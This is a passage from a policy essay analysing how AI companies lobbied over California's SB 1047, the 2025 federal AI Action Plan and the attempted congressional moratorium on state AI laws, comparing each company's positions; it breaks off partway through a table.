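The bill also stated that it would not apply where federal law preempted it. The Supremacy Clause would have had that effect anyway, but the provision makes it harder to argue that California was trying to keep Congress from regulating frontier AI. There was no patchwork of state laws at the time, because no other state had a frontier safety law. Other states might have passed conflicting ones, although the three state laws adopted since then are very similar.

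Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. He also complained that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill," as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). His complaint is nearly right, since Kwon objected to state officials enforcing the safety protocols and warned that engineers and companies might leave California, but did not argue that the tests or audits themselves were unreasonable.

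OpenAI already preferred federal rules in 2023, when Altman asked for a federal agency, along with binding tests and independent audits of future models. Yet the company opposed SB 1047, which would have required such tests and audits, and Kwon's letter did not repeat Altman's request for licensing. The federal-only argument is a good reason for Congress to write the rules, but a much weaker reason to have no binding rules until it does, which was the practical result of OpenAI's position.

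Prominent Democrats shared OpenAI's opposition to the bill. Kwon cited Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, and the former speaker Nancy Pelosi. In an August 19 letter, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the amendments but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill."

### Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz

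Google's head of AI policy, Alice Friend, wrote to Assembly members and the Newsom administration in June. She argued that the bill would hurt innovation without doing much about known risks, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). The Markup reported that Google also warned that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Because Google had never asked for a frontier licensing agency, its opposition was a smaller change than OpenAI's.

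The Markup also counted Microsoft among the technology giants that opposed the bill, which is more surprising because the company had supported licensing in 2023.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, set out the company's objections in a letter to Wiener in June. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reports that he accused the state of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and of placing unrealistic obligations on open-source developers. Meta was worried about liability for downloaded copies of Llama.

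The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which supported the bill, found some merit in this concern. It compared the roughly 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, reportedly used to train GPT-4 with the 200,000 or so that can be enough to start changing a model's behavior. A small amount of fine-tuning might therefore undo a developer's safeguards, and the committee doubted that the original developer could guarantee the model's safety after such changes. The August amendments eased the problem by requiring developers to take reasonable care instead of providing assurance, but a developer could still be liable if its model had materially helped someone cause a catastrophe.

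Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, open models from abroad, probably China, would overtake American ones within a year. By late 2026 the best open models were Chinese, although the bill never took effect.

On August 2, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent Wiener the most detailed attack on the bill. Amendments soon addressed some of the firm's objections. Wiener removed the perjury clause, which the firm had opposed. The firm had also correctly pointed out that the shutdown duty, as drafted, covered models outside the developer's control, and the final text limited the duty to models the developer controls.

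Its claim that the bill would cover start-ups was weaker. The firm noted that many AI start-ups had raised more than $100 million, but the bill counted only the cost of computing used to train a single model. The firm also identified three existing models above 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, and the committee estimated that no covered model existed yet.

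The firm also argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce. It cited *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which a majority of the justices accepted that courts may weigh such burdens. But the pork producers lost, and California kept its rules on how out-of-state farmers must house pigs whose meat is sold in California. A challenge to SB 1047 would have been serious but far from certain to succeed.

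Andreessen Horowitz's more basic objection was to regulating developers at all. The firm noted that federal law already prohibits building biological weapons and carrying out large cyberattacks. But those laws apply to the attacker and put no duty on the company whose model the attacker used. The firm would have objected to a federal version of SB 1047 for the same reason, so whether regulation was state or federal was a secondary issue for it.

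Trade groups had argued for leaving AI safety to the federal government months before OpenAI did. On March 26 CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, led a coalition that described AI safety as an issue "appropriately being addressed at the federal level." When it asked Newsom for a veto, CalChamber (2024) still complained of "liability risks regardless of culpability," although by then the bill required reasonable care, which is a test of culpability.

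### Support from Musk and laboratory employees

Elon Musk broke with the other heads of frontier companies on August 26, when he posted on X that the bill was a tough call but that California should probably pass it. The short post committed xAI to very little, though the company was training large models and would have had to comply once a model crossed the bill's thresholds. Musk's support was consistent with his signing of the 2023 pause letter, but he was also suing OpenAI at the time and had reasons to set himself apart from it.

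Employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta also signed a letter supporting the bill, according to Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter*. Because they were disagreeing with their employers' stated positions, the letter shows that concern about catastrophic risk inside these companies was more than public relations, though it reveals little about what management believed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that year, told The Markup that in 2022 Microsoft had released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the approval that internal safety rules required. He thought SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly, because the bill protected workers who took such concerns to the state. "I don't think the company should be trusted to follow their own procedures appropriately," he said.

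### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 on August 28, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*). The Senate approved the final text the next day, and Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost. He warned that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security." The bill did have this weakness, because a state agency could update the computing threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could lower the $100 million training-cost threshold. A dangerous model that cost less than that to train would not have been covered. But this objection is a reason to cover more models, which none of the companies opposing the bill had requested.

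Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. IBM and Google had taken a similar view in 2023, and his objection has the same weakness as theirs when the danger comes from a general-purpose chatbot.

Newsom gave the companies the veto they wanted, but he did not accept the federal-only argument, which was OpenAI's main reason for seeking it. He wrote that he disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. It is unclear from his message how much the companies' lobbying influenced him. He had warned against overregulation as early as May, when he also said the state had an obligation to lead.

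Critics saw the campaign against the bill as hypocritical. Lovely (2024) wrote in *The Nation* that AI's leaders "say they want regulation—until someone tries to regulate them." This criticism applies more to OpenAI and Microsoft than to Meta or Andreessen Horowitz, which had never asked for rules of this kind. It applies only partly to Anthropic, because the company weakened the bill and then came close to endorsing it.

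All of this happened before Donald Trump won the presidential election on November 5, 2024. Trade groups argued for leaving AI safety to the federal government in March, and OpenAI did so in August, while Biden was president and his executive order was in force. Trump's victory therefore cannot explain why these companies opposed a state safety law, although it may help explain what they asked for next. Kwon's letter asked California to leave frontier safety to Congress, but it did not ask Congress to bar states from regulating it.

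## What companies asked of the Trump administration in early 2025

On January 20, 2025, his first day in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had set reporting rules for developers. On January 23, he signed Executive Order 14179, which called for an AI Action Plan to strengthen American dominance in the technology. On February 6, the White House science office asked for public comments. *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the federal research coordination office NITRD, reports 10,068 responses.

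In their comments, OpenAI and Google asked for federal preemption of state rules on frontier models. Anthropic asked for government testing and tighter export controls, and did not mention preemption.

The companies knew what the administration wanted to hear. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris on February 11 that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety," according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, and both OpenAI and Google cited the speech approvingly. The submissions also often mention R1, a free model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January and that came close to the best American models. The submissions are good evidence of what each company thought it could get from this administration, but weaker evidence of what its leaders believed about risk.

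### OpenAI's voluntary partnership

In a submission dated March 13, OpenAI (2025) proposed "a tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership" between AI companies and the federal government. The Commerce Department would oversee it, perhaps through a "reimagined" version of the AI Safety Institute.

Companies that joined would keep the government informed about their models' risks and abilities, and could test models at secure federal sites. Officials would compare American models with foreign ones, check the foreign ones for back doors, and coordinate technical standards for protecting frontier models. Companies would receive classified intelligence about threats, protection for the information they shared, and easier access to government contracts. They would also get "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security." OpenAI's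 example of such a regulation was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed almost six months earlier.

According to Insurance Journal, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told a reporter that part of the incentive for sharing models should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff." He expected the state process to be much worse than federal review.

The program OpenAI proposed in 2025 set no standard that a model had to meet. If a company joined and federal testers found that its new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, the testers could warn the company, but it could still release the model and keep its protection from state law. Under the licensing system that Altman requested in 2023, an agency could have refused permission to release it. Companies that stayed out of the 2025 program would remain subject to state law. That gave them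 some incentive to join, but only where a state had a frontier safety law, and no state had one in March 2025.

The government would also have gained little that was new. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that most leading developers, including OpenAI, had already volunteered for this kind of testing under Biden. He also wrote that OpenAI did not want federal legislation, which is not quite right. OpenAI conceded in a footnote to its submission that preemption "will require an act of Congress," so it did need a federal law, but one that removed state duties without creating federal ones.

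OpenAI may not have originated the bargain. Two days earlier, the trade association TechNet (2025) had proposed a voluntary partnership in which government and industry would "share learnings and access, where appropriate," in exchange for preemption of state rules that "bog down innovation." OpenAI wrote of the government "receiving learnings and access, where appropriate," and of a patchwork "bogging down innovation." The overlap is too close to be chance, but it is unclear who wrote the passage first. Unlike OpenAI, TechNet also accepted "narrowly tailored requirements" for the models most likely to threaten national security.

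### China, chips and copyright

OpenAI presented nearly everything it wanted as a way to beat China, which it said had four advantages. As an authoritarian state, China could marshal money, energy and talent quickly, and it could press poorer countries to adopt its technology along with its infrastructure loans. The other two advantages came from American and European laws. OpenAI argued that state AI laws would burden American companies more than Chinese ones because states could enforce them more easily against American companies. It said copyright law would also put American companies at a disadvantage if they had to respect it when training models and Chinese companies ignored it.

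OpenAI wanted the government to defend the view that training a model on copyrighted works is "fair use," which needs no permission or payment. Without fair use, the company wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over." Authors and news organizations were then suing OpenAI over this question.

OpenAI proposed changes to the diffusion rule, a January regulation from the Biden administration that sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy advanced American AI chips. OpenAI wanted to move many more countries into the top tier if they committed to "democratic AI principles," and to lift the limits on how much computing power they could buy. The middle tier would hold only countries that had let chips reach America's adversaries, and China and its close partners would stay cut off. This would have protected the American lead in hardware while giving OpenAI a larger market.

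Platformer observed that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had sought before DeepSeek was widely known. Preemption was one such policy. OpenAI's Jason Kwon had complained of a patchwork of state laws in his letter against SB 1047, five months before DeepSeek released its R1 model. R1 added little to the case for preemption, because OpenAI judged its reasoning to be "at best on par with several US models," and American companies had built those models while states were free to regulate them.

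### Google, Meta, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz

In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google also urged the administration to preempt "a chaotic patchwork of state laws on frontier AI development," calling the matter "properly a federal prerogative." It wanted a national framework for frontier models, focused on national security, but proposed no duty for developers under it. The Commerce Department would create voluntary evaluations for major risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones. Google wanted developers to be able to "test once, run everywhere," with other countries accepting the results of tests done by a developer's own government.

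Google was firmer about what governments should not do. It wrote that they should "generally not impose regulatory checkpoints on the development of underlying AI models," which rules out licensing. It opposed broad disclosure rules and wanted the companies that deploy a model, rather than its developer, to bear most of the responsibility for the results. "Nor should developers bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users," it wrote. Anthropic had argued nearly the opposite to California in July 2024, when it accepted that a developer with a poor safety protocol should share liability for a catastrophe caused by someone else. Since 2023, Google had preferred to regulate uses of AI through existing agencies, but its request to preempt state law was new.

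Meta spent most of its submission defending downloadable models. It warned that export controls on them would let companies like DeepSeek set the global standard, according to Platformer, and asked Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data is fair use. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* reported that Meta also complained about the costs that differing state rules would impose.

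Microsoft, which had designed a licensing system in 2023, now emphasized electricity, data and job training. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) listed the company's main requests, which included support for NIST and stronger protection against AI fraud, but not licensing or preemption. PYMNTS reported that Microsoft was spending more than $50 billion on American AI infrastructure that year, which helps explain its interest in faster building permits.

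Andreessen Horowitz argued for federal leadership and against federal rules on development. In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) wrote that Washington, "not individual states," must lead in regulating a national market for AI models, while states police harmful conduct within their borders. They also asked the government to regulate harms and leave model development alone, arguing that the law forbids using a computer to hurt people without dictating how to build one. Under the two requests together, only Washington could have regulated how companies build models, and it would not have done so. a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* compares the situation to the space race, in which neither Texas nor California set American policy. But Congress had created NASA and paid for a national program, so the comparison supports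 federal action more than federal inaction.

The firm's concern for small companies is more persuasive. Some start-ups have no lawyer on staff, and a reporting rule that costs Google almost nothing could be expensive for them. This is a reason to exempt small developers, as SB 1047 largely did through its cost threshold.

Banks and other companies that use AI also wanted preemption. PYMNTS reported that Uber and JPMorgan Chase asked for it in their comments, and Just Security quoted the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, asking for federal legislation "with strong preemption." These businesses mostly worry about state rules on lending, hiring or pricing, not about tests for biological weapons. Preemption in general therefore had much broader support than the version OpenAI wanted.

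### Anthropic's requests

Anthropic (2025) submitted its comments on March 6, a week before OpenAI and Google. It predicted that AI systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most fields could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027," and most of its security proposals depend on that forecast.

Anthropic wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, give it secure computing facilities, and have NIST develop national security tests for powerful models, American or foreign. It reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements in its capacity to support aspects of biological weapons development." It had also tested DeepSeek's R1 and found that the model answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was clearly malicious, though Anthropic did not consider R1 dangerous in itself.

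Anthropic was more cautious about compulsory testing than it had been in 2023, when Amodei wanted every new model to pass tests before sale. It now wrote that developers "should be required" to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed that AI systems posed them, and that the government first needed the means to gather such evidence. It did not say that models should have to pass the tests. Nor did it argue that its own finding about Claude helped meet the condition for requiring them, though it might seem to.

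Anthropic's export proposals were stricter than its competitors'. It wanted to ban sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with existing limits. Under the diffusion rule, buyers in middle-tier countries could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a license. Anthropic wanted a lower limit because smugglers could exploit the exemption. It also wanted high-risk countries to sign anti-smuggling agreements with the United States before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 American chips. Google, which sells cloud computing abroad, complained that the diffusion rule imposed "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers. Anthropic sold no chips and had no comparable cloud business, so the controls would have cost it less.

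Platformer described Anthropic as hiding its safety concerns in the language of national security. It also counted the word "safety" only once in OpenAI's submission, although the word appears there at least three times, once in the name of the AI Safety Institute. Even so, OpenAI and Google each mentioned chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks only in passing and only as matters of national security. None of the three companies wrote about human extinction, although Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had all signed the statement on that risk less than two years earlier.

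| Organization | Preemption sought? | Federal duty on developers to replace state law | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, from frontier safety laws, for companies that join the partnership | None; participation is voluntary | Mentioned briefly as a national security risk |
| Google | Yes, from state laws affecting frontier models | None; evaluations are voluntary | Mentioned briefly as a national security risk |
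| Meta | Objected to the cost of differing state rules | None among its main requests | Not a theme; Platformer found no use of the word "safety" |
| Microsoft | Not among its main requests | None among its main requests | Not among its main requests, which covered fraud and cybersecurity |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Yes in substance: federal control over models, with states policing conduct | None; existing laws would apply to misuse | Objected to rules based on "speculative fear" |
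| TechNet | Yes, a moratorium on state frontier laws until national standards exist | Narrow requirements for models with significant national security risks | Mentioned briefly as a national security risk |
| Anthropic | No | Testing, if evidence shows critical national security risks | Discussed at length, especially biological weapons |

The table covers only requests the organizations made in their own names. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for managing severe risks from advanced AI. The Forum's *FMF Response* (2025) focused on national security risks, so a company could leave that subject largely to the Forum and use its own submission to address electricity and copyright.

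### The patchwork argument

Companies usually state the patchwork argument in a sentence or two. Written out in full, it has five steps:

1. States are about to pass many laws that bind AI developers.
2. The laws will differ enough that a developer cannot satisfy them all with one set of practices.
3. Complying with them will slow American developers substantially.
4. Chinese developers will not bear the same burden, so China will gain.
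5. Congress should therefore override the state laws.

The companies supported the first step of their argument with a count of AI bills. OpenAI cited "781 and counting." *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025) gave a count of 741 as of the week before, from the R Street Institute, a think tank. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, traced the companies' figures to the consulting firm MultiState, whose tracker listed nearly 800. Another count that spring reached 893. The totals depend on the date and on what counts as an AI bill, but the number had risen, since TechNet put the total for all of 2024 at nearly 700.

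These figures count bills that mention AI, including bills that would not bind OpenAI if enacted. IAPP noted that not all of them placed requirements on the private sector. Some would set up study commissions or govern how state agencies use chatbots, while others concern political deepfakes or landlords who set rents with an algorithm. Some also overlap, as Meyer noted of proposals in Texas and California on discrimination by AI. The protection that OpenAI specified covered only rules on "frontier model security" and would not have affected most of the bills, although Bloomberg Government published the claim that preemption could eliminate all 781 "instantly."

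Very few of the bills fit OpenAI's description. New York's RAISE Act, introduced that March, would have required safety protocols from the largest developers, and an Illinois bill had a similar aim. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, at that stage would have protected whistleblowers and started planning for a public computing cluster, but did not require testing. Even ten such bills would have made up little more than 1 percent of the 781.

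More laws than that affect frontier developers. California had already required developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data, and Colorado's AI Act placed duties on both the developers of systems used in decisions about jobs or loans and the employers and banks that use them. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot in every state has reason to track many bills besides those about catastrophe. But the California and Colorado laws are consumer protection and civil rights laws, and OpenAI had told Wiener in 2024 that states could reasonably make rules on hiring bias and deepfakes.

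Most bills also fail to become law. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted in 2025, out of more than a thousand introduced. Two of the adopted measures, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, were frontier safety laws. Companies could not have known this in March, and they had to lobby before bills passed to influence them. Still, the number of pending bills is a much better measure of legislators' attention than of the burden on developers.

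The second step is the claim that state laws differ from one another. TechNet complained that state bills defined AI differently and required different disclosures. In TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*, the Forrester analyst Alla Valente imagined "50 sets of AI regulations that all look vastly different." Such differences matter less when one law is simply stricter than another, because a company can follow the strictest law everywhere. If one state requires incident reports within 72 hours and another within 15 days, a developer that always reports within 72 hours satisfies both. Differences are a serious problem when laws conflict, or when each state requires its own forms, audits and definitions. The frontier safety laws passed since then create few such conflicts.

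In these submissions, no company estimated what state frontier laws would cost or how many weeks they would add to a model's release. The best evidence from a company that would have faced such costs was Amodei's earlier statement that complying with the amended SB 1047 would be manageable. OpenAI's concern about liability was more substantial. A company can predict fairly well what a safety document will cost, but it can't predict the cost of a lawsuit after a catastrophe, and fear of one might make it hold back a model. Supporters of SB 1047 saw this deterrent as the purpose of the law.

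OpenAI was right that California could more easily collect a fine from a company based there than from DeepSeek, particularly when people download a Chinese model and run it themselves. But Chinese developers are regulated too. Since August 2023, Beijing has required companies to complete a security assessment and register many public chatbots with the government before launch. Those rules mostly concern political content and do little to prevent a pandemic, but DeepSeek caught up with American companies while subject to them. A modest state safety rule is therefore unlikely to determine by itself whether American or Chinese companies lead in AI.

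The case for preemption also depends on the country gaining more in speed than it loses in safety when state laws are removed, a premise companies rarely state. One way to make this true is to replace the state rules with a federal rule of similar strength. Dean Ball, a technology policy analyst sympathetic to preemption, criticized OpenAI for asking Washington to displace state law without proposing a national framework to replace it. Ball joined the White House science office in April and helped write the Action Plan.

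Although OpenAI could argue that its proposed partnership was the framework, the partnership would have created channels for information and contracts, not the duties that a state safety law imposes. Google's "unified national framework" was open to the same objection. TechNet's proposal was better because it tied the moratorium to the adoption of national standards, although Congress could have prolonged the moratorium indefinitely by not adopting any.

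Federal standards could also reduce the patchwork of state laws without preempting any of them. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, wanted to preserve the AI Safety Institute. In a passage reproduced by Just Security, it argued that without federal standards to draw on, states would each invent their own. If federal experts published a good test for biological risk, legislators in New York and California could both refer to it, much as SB 1047 would have required developers to consider the institute's guidance.

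### Altman's testimony in May 2025

Altman testified before the Senate again on May 8, 2025, this time to the Commerce Committee, alongside Microsoft's Brad Smith. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for America to follow the European Union and create a heavy-handed prior-approval process for AI. Altman said it would be "disastrous."

Altman had asked Congress in May 2023 to require licenses, which are a form of prior approval, so his two answers appear to conflict. But Cruz had framed the question to invite agreement, and one can oppose a heavy-handed process while supporting a careful one. Cruz was also wrong about Europe, whose AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and assess their risks but does not make them wait for official permission. Altman did not draw these distinctions or mention the licensing agency he had once proposed.

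Altman had wanted licensing only for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, so he could consistently oppose prior approval for current models. But OpenAI had opened its March submission by describing an American industry that "approaches artificial general intelligence." By the company's own account, the industry was closer to meeting Altman's condition for licensing than when he set it, yet OpenAI was asking for less oversight.

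Asked whether the industry could regulate itself, Altman said that some policy was good but that it could easily go too far, and that he had grown more worried about this as he learned how the world works. He found it hard to imagine complying with fifty different sets of state rules and preferred one light-touch federal framework. He had favored federal rules before, but he no longer called for strict rules on the most advanced models.

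### What the Action Plan adopted

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, three weeks after the Senate struck a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The plan was not binding, and AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* notes that the plan applies mainly to the government and not to private companies. Trump signed three executive orders the same day, on data center permits, AI exports and "woke AI" in federal agencies. Unlike the plan, these orders were binding on the agencies, according to IAPP's *AI in every home*.

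The companies got much of what they wanted on building and selling AI. The administration's plan promised faster permits for data centers, more federal use of AI, support for downloadable models and help with exports. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Microsoft's chief lobbyist, Fred Humphries, praised the plan for speeding up infrastructure. The plan did not address copyright, but Trump said in a speech on the day of its release that AI companies could not be expected to pay for everything their models learned from.

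The plan also included some of what Anthropic had requested. It kept the AI Safety Institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and told it to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The administration also proposed biosecurity measures and promised to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI" (reprinted in CNAS, 2025). It did not make testing mandatory. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the work on testing but still called for strict export controls and transparency standards for developers. The administration had restricted sales of the H20 chip to China in April, as Anthropic had asked, but moved to allow them again in July.

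The administration took a middle course on state law. It said the federal government should not send AI-related funds to states with burdensome AI rules, but should also not interfere with states' right to "pass prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation." Federal agencies would consider a state's AI rules when awarding money. LawAI, a legal research institute, found it hard to identify any significant AI-related funding that states were then receiving, so the threat to withhold funds had little force until the administration applied it to broadband funding that December.

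The plan also had the Federal Communications Commission examine whether state AI laws interfered with its duties. LawAI took this to suggest that the commission might preempt some of those laws under the Communications Act of 1934, which was written for telephones and radio. This was much less than the clear federal override OpenAI and Google had requested in March, and it still depended on authority that only Congress could grant.

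## The attempt to bar state AI laws, May to July 2025

Congress took up preemption before the White House had finished its Action Plan. On May 13, 2025, five days after Altman's second Senate appearance, the House Energy and Commerce Committee began work on its part of President Trump's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The committee's Republicans had included in it a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Over the next seven weeks, senators made states' access to broadband money depend on observing the ban, cut the ban to five years in a last attempt to save it, and then voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

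The ban went well beyond what most of the companies had requested that spring. OpenAI, Google and TechNet had asked for relief from state rules on frontier models, but the House bill covered nearly every state rule written specifically for AI and set no federal standard to replace them.

### The House ban

Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, a detailed newsletter article on the lobbying, traces the idea to the policy analyst Adam Thierer. In May 2024 Thierer proposed a "learning period moratorium" in a post for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that Google and Amazon help fund. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, asked Altman and Microsoft's Brad Smith about such a learning period at the hearing on May 8, 2025. According to Fortune (2025), Altman was unsure what the term meant but liked the sound of a single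 light-touch federal approach, and Smith gave the idea measured support.

At the same hearing, according to the transcript Tech Policy Press published, Cruz cited as a precedent the moratorium on internet taxes that Congress enacted in 1998, which he described as lasting ten years. The original moratorium lasted three years, though Congress kept extending it. It barred only certain taxes, so states could still regulate online fraud and privacy.

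The House text would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments' Ability* reprints the wording and its exceptions. States could have kept criminal laws, laws that made AI easier to deploy, and "generally applicable" laws that treated AI like any other technology. A state could still have prosecuted someone who used a chatbot to commit fraud, but it could not have enforced a rule requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI.

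*Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (Cantwell, 2025), by the staff of Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, lists laws at risk. They include California's rules on disclosing training data, Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, and bans on using algorithms to set rents. Seventeen states let consumers opt out of automated profiling, and the ban would have ended that right where AI did the profiling. It would also have stopped victims of sexually explicit deepfakes from suing under several state laws, though prosecutors could still have brought criminal charges.

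Estimates of how many state laws the ban would have affected vary with what counts as an AI law. The advocacy group Public Citizen found more than 200 laws that the ban would probably have displaced, while The Markup cited Stanford researchers who counted 131 AI regulations in 43 states since 2016. No state had yet enacted a frontier safety law of the kind OpenAI had complained about. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act that June, and California was still considering SB 53. The House text would have kept both states from enforcing these measures until 2035.

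Center for American Progress Action, the advocacy arm of a liberal think tank, also argues that the ban would have stopped local governments from restricting data centers. The National Conference of State Legislatures raised the same concern in May 2025. The bill defined an AI system to include any "hardware, tool, or utility" that operates even partly by using AI. That definition was loose enough that a company could have sued over a local restriction, though a court might well have decided that a zoning rule regulates a building and not an AI system.

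Obsolete writes that Congress had never really overridden state laws without putting a federal rule in their place, but the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is a partial exception. It barred states from regulating fares and routes while Congress was dismantling its own controls on them, though the federal government went on regulating air safety. The AI ban came with no comparable federal regulation, as some of its supporters must have known. Representative Jay Obernolte, a leading proponent in the House, had told a conference in February that "we can't preempt something with nothing."

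In committee, Republicans defeated a Democratic amendment to delete the ban, 29 to 24. The House passed the whole bill on May 22 by a single vote.

### Why senators tied the ban to spending

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats. A budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, so each party tries to fit its priorities into one. The Byrd rule limits this by excluding provisions that do not affect the budget, or whose effect on it is merely incidental to some other policy. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions comply.

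A ban on enforcing state laws neither spends nor raises money. Inside Global Tech (2025), a blog by lawyers at Covington, explained that the House's blanket ban would therefore probably have broken the Senate's Byrd rule, which restricts budget reconciliation bills to provisions that affect spending or revenue. On June 5, Cruz's committee released a version that made the moratorium a condition for receiving money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal fund for extending internet access. States could keep their AI laws only by giving up the money. According to the blog, the link to spending "smoothed the path" to approval.

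The approval was still a surprise. Bobby Kogan, a budget expert at the Center for American Progress, had argued that even a conditional version would probably fail because the condition was incidental to the funding. Jason Van Beek, a former Senate aide lobbying for the Future of Life Institute against the moratorium, told Obsolete that the ruling shocked him. By then Cruz's text called the ban a "temporary pause" (Axios, 2025), though it would still last ten years.

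Cruz's text also added $500 million to the program, and Cruz said only states that volunteered for a share of the new money would have to suspend their AI laws. His opponents read the condition as covering all of the program's money, because the draft applied it to money made available under "this section," the section that created the entire program. *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), a Center for American Progress article, also pointed out that every state would have to certify its compliance, including those that wanted none of the new money.

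Utah, for example, had a $317 million allocation and a law requiring some businesses to tell customers when they are talking to an AI. Cantwell argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that federal officials could freeze or withdraw the money unless Utah stopped enforcing that law. If Congress had divided the new fund in the same proportions as the old one, Utah's share would have been less than $4 million.

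Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department ran the program, made the opponents' reading more plausible. On the day the committee published the text, he wrote that the bill would end "the chaos of 50 different state laws" by creating a national standard. The bill contained no such standard, and a truly voluntary program could not have overridden the laws of states that stayed out.

On June 26 the parliamentarian asked for another rewrite, and senators published one the next day. Obsolete interpreted the new text as putting a state's existing broadband money at risk only if the state accepted some of the $500 million. The Center for American Progress thought the changes fixed nearly all the problems it had found. But *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025), by Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, argued that a court would most likely still apply the condition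 to the whole program.

They also thought companies could enforce the moratorium themselves. The text said that a state receiving the money could not "enforce" its AI laws, and courts had let private parties sue under similar wording in the airline act. If they were right, a state that took the money could not have escaped the moratorium by paying it back, and an AI company facing a state lawsuit could have asked a judge to dismiss the case.

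The pressure would have been strongest in rural states, many of them Republican. Montana and New York expected similar amounts from the broadband program, but according to Obsolete the money equaled 22 percent of Montana's state budget and 0.3 percent of New York's. California and New York, which supporters of preemption often complained about, were among the states that could most easily have refused the money.

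### The Blackburn-Cruz compromise

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of the first Republicans to object. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to stop people from using AI to copy a musician's voice without consent, and she had long worked on children's safety online. On June 29, she and Cruz agreed to keep the condition on federal money but shorten the pause from ten years to five and exempt laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness.

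A state could enforce a law covered by the exceptions only if the law did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued in *The AI Moratorium* that the ELVIS Act would probably fail this test, because nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. On their reading, the compromise would probably not have protected the laws that Blackburn wanted to save.

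Supporters thought this was alarmist. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* presented the new list as a clarification, since earlier drafts had already exempted generally applicable laws. That explanation fits a law against unfair business practices, which applies to everyone, better than a law about AI imitations of singers, which the earlier drafts might not have exempted. Arnold and Bullock admitted that other readings were possible, but a state would have had to win that argument in court before it could rely on the exception.

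The June drafts and the House ban covered much the same state laws, though the Senate versions bound only states that took the money.

| Kind of state law | House ban and June broadband versions | Blackburn-Cruz text |
|---|---|---|
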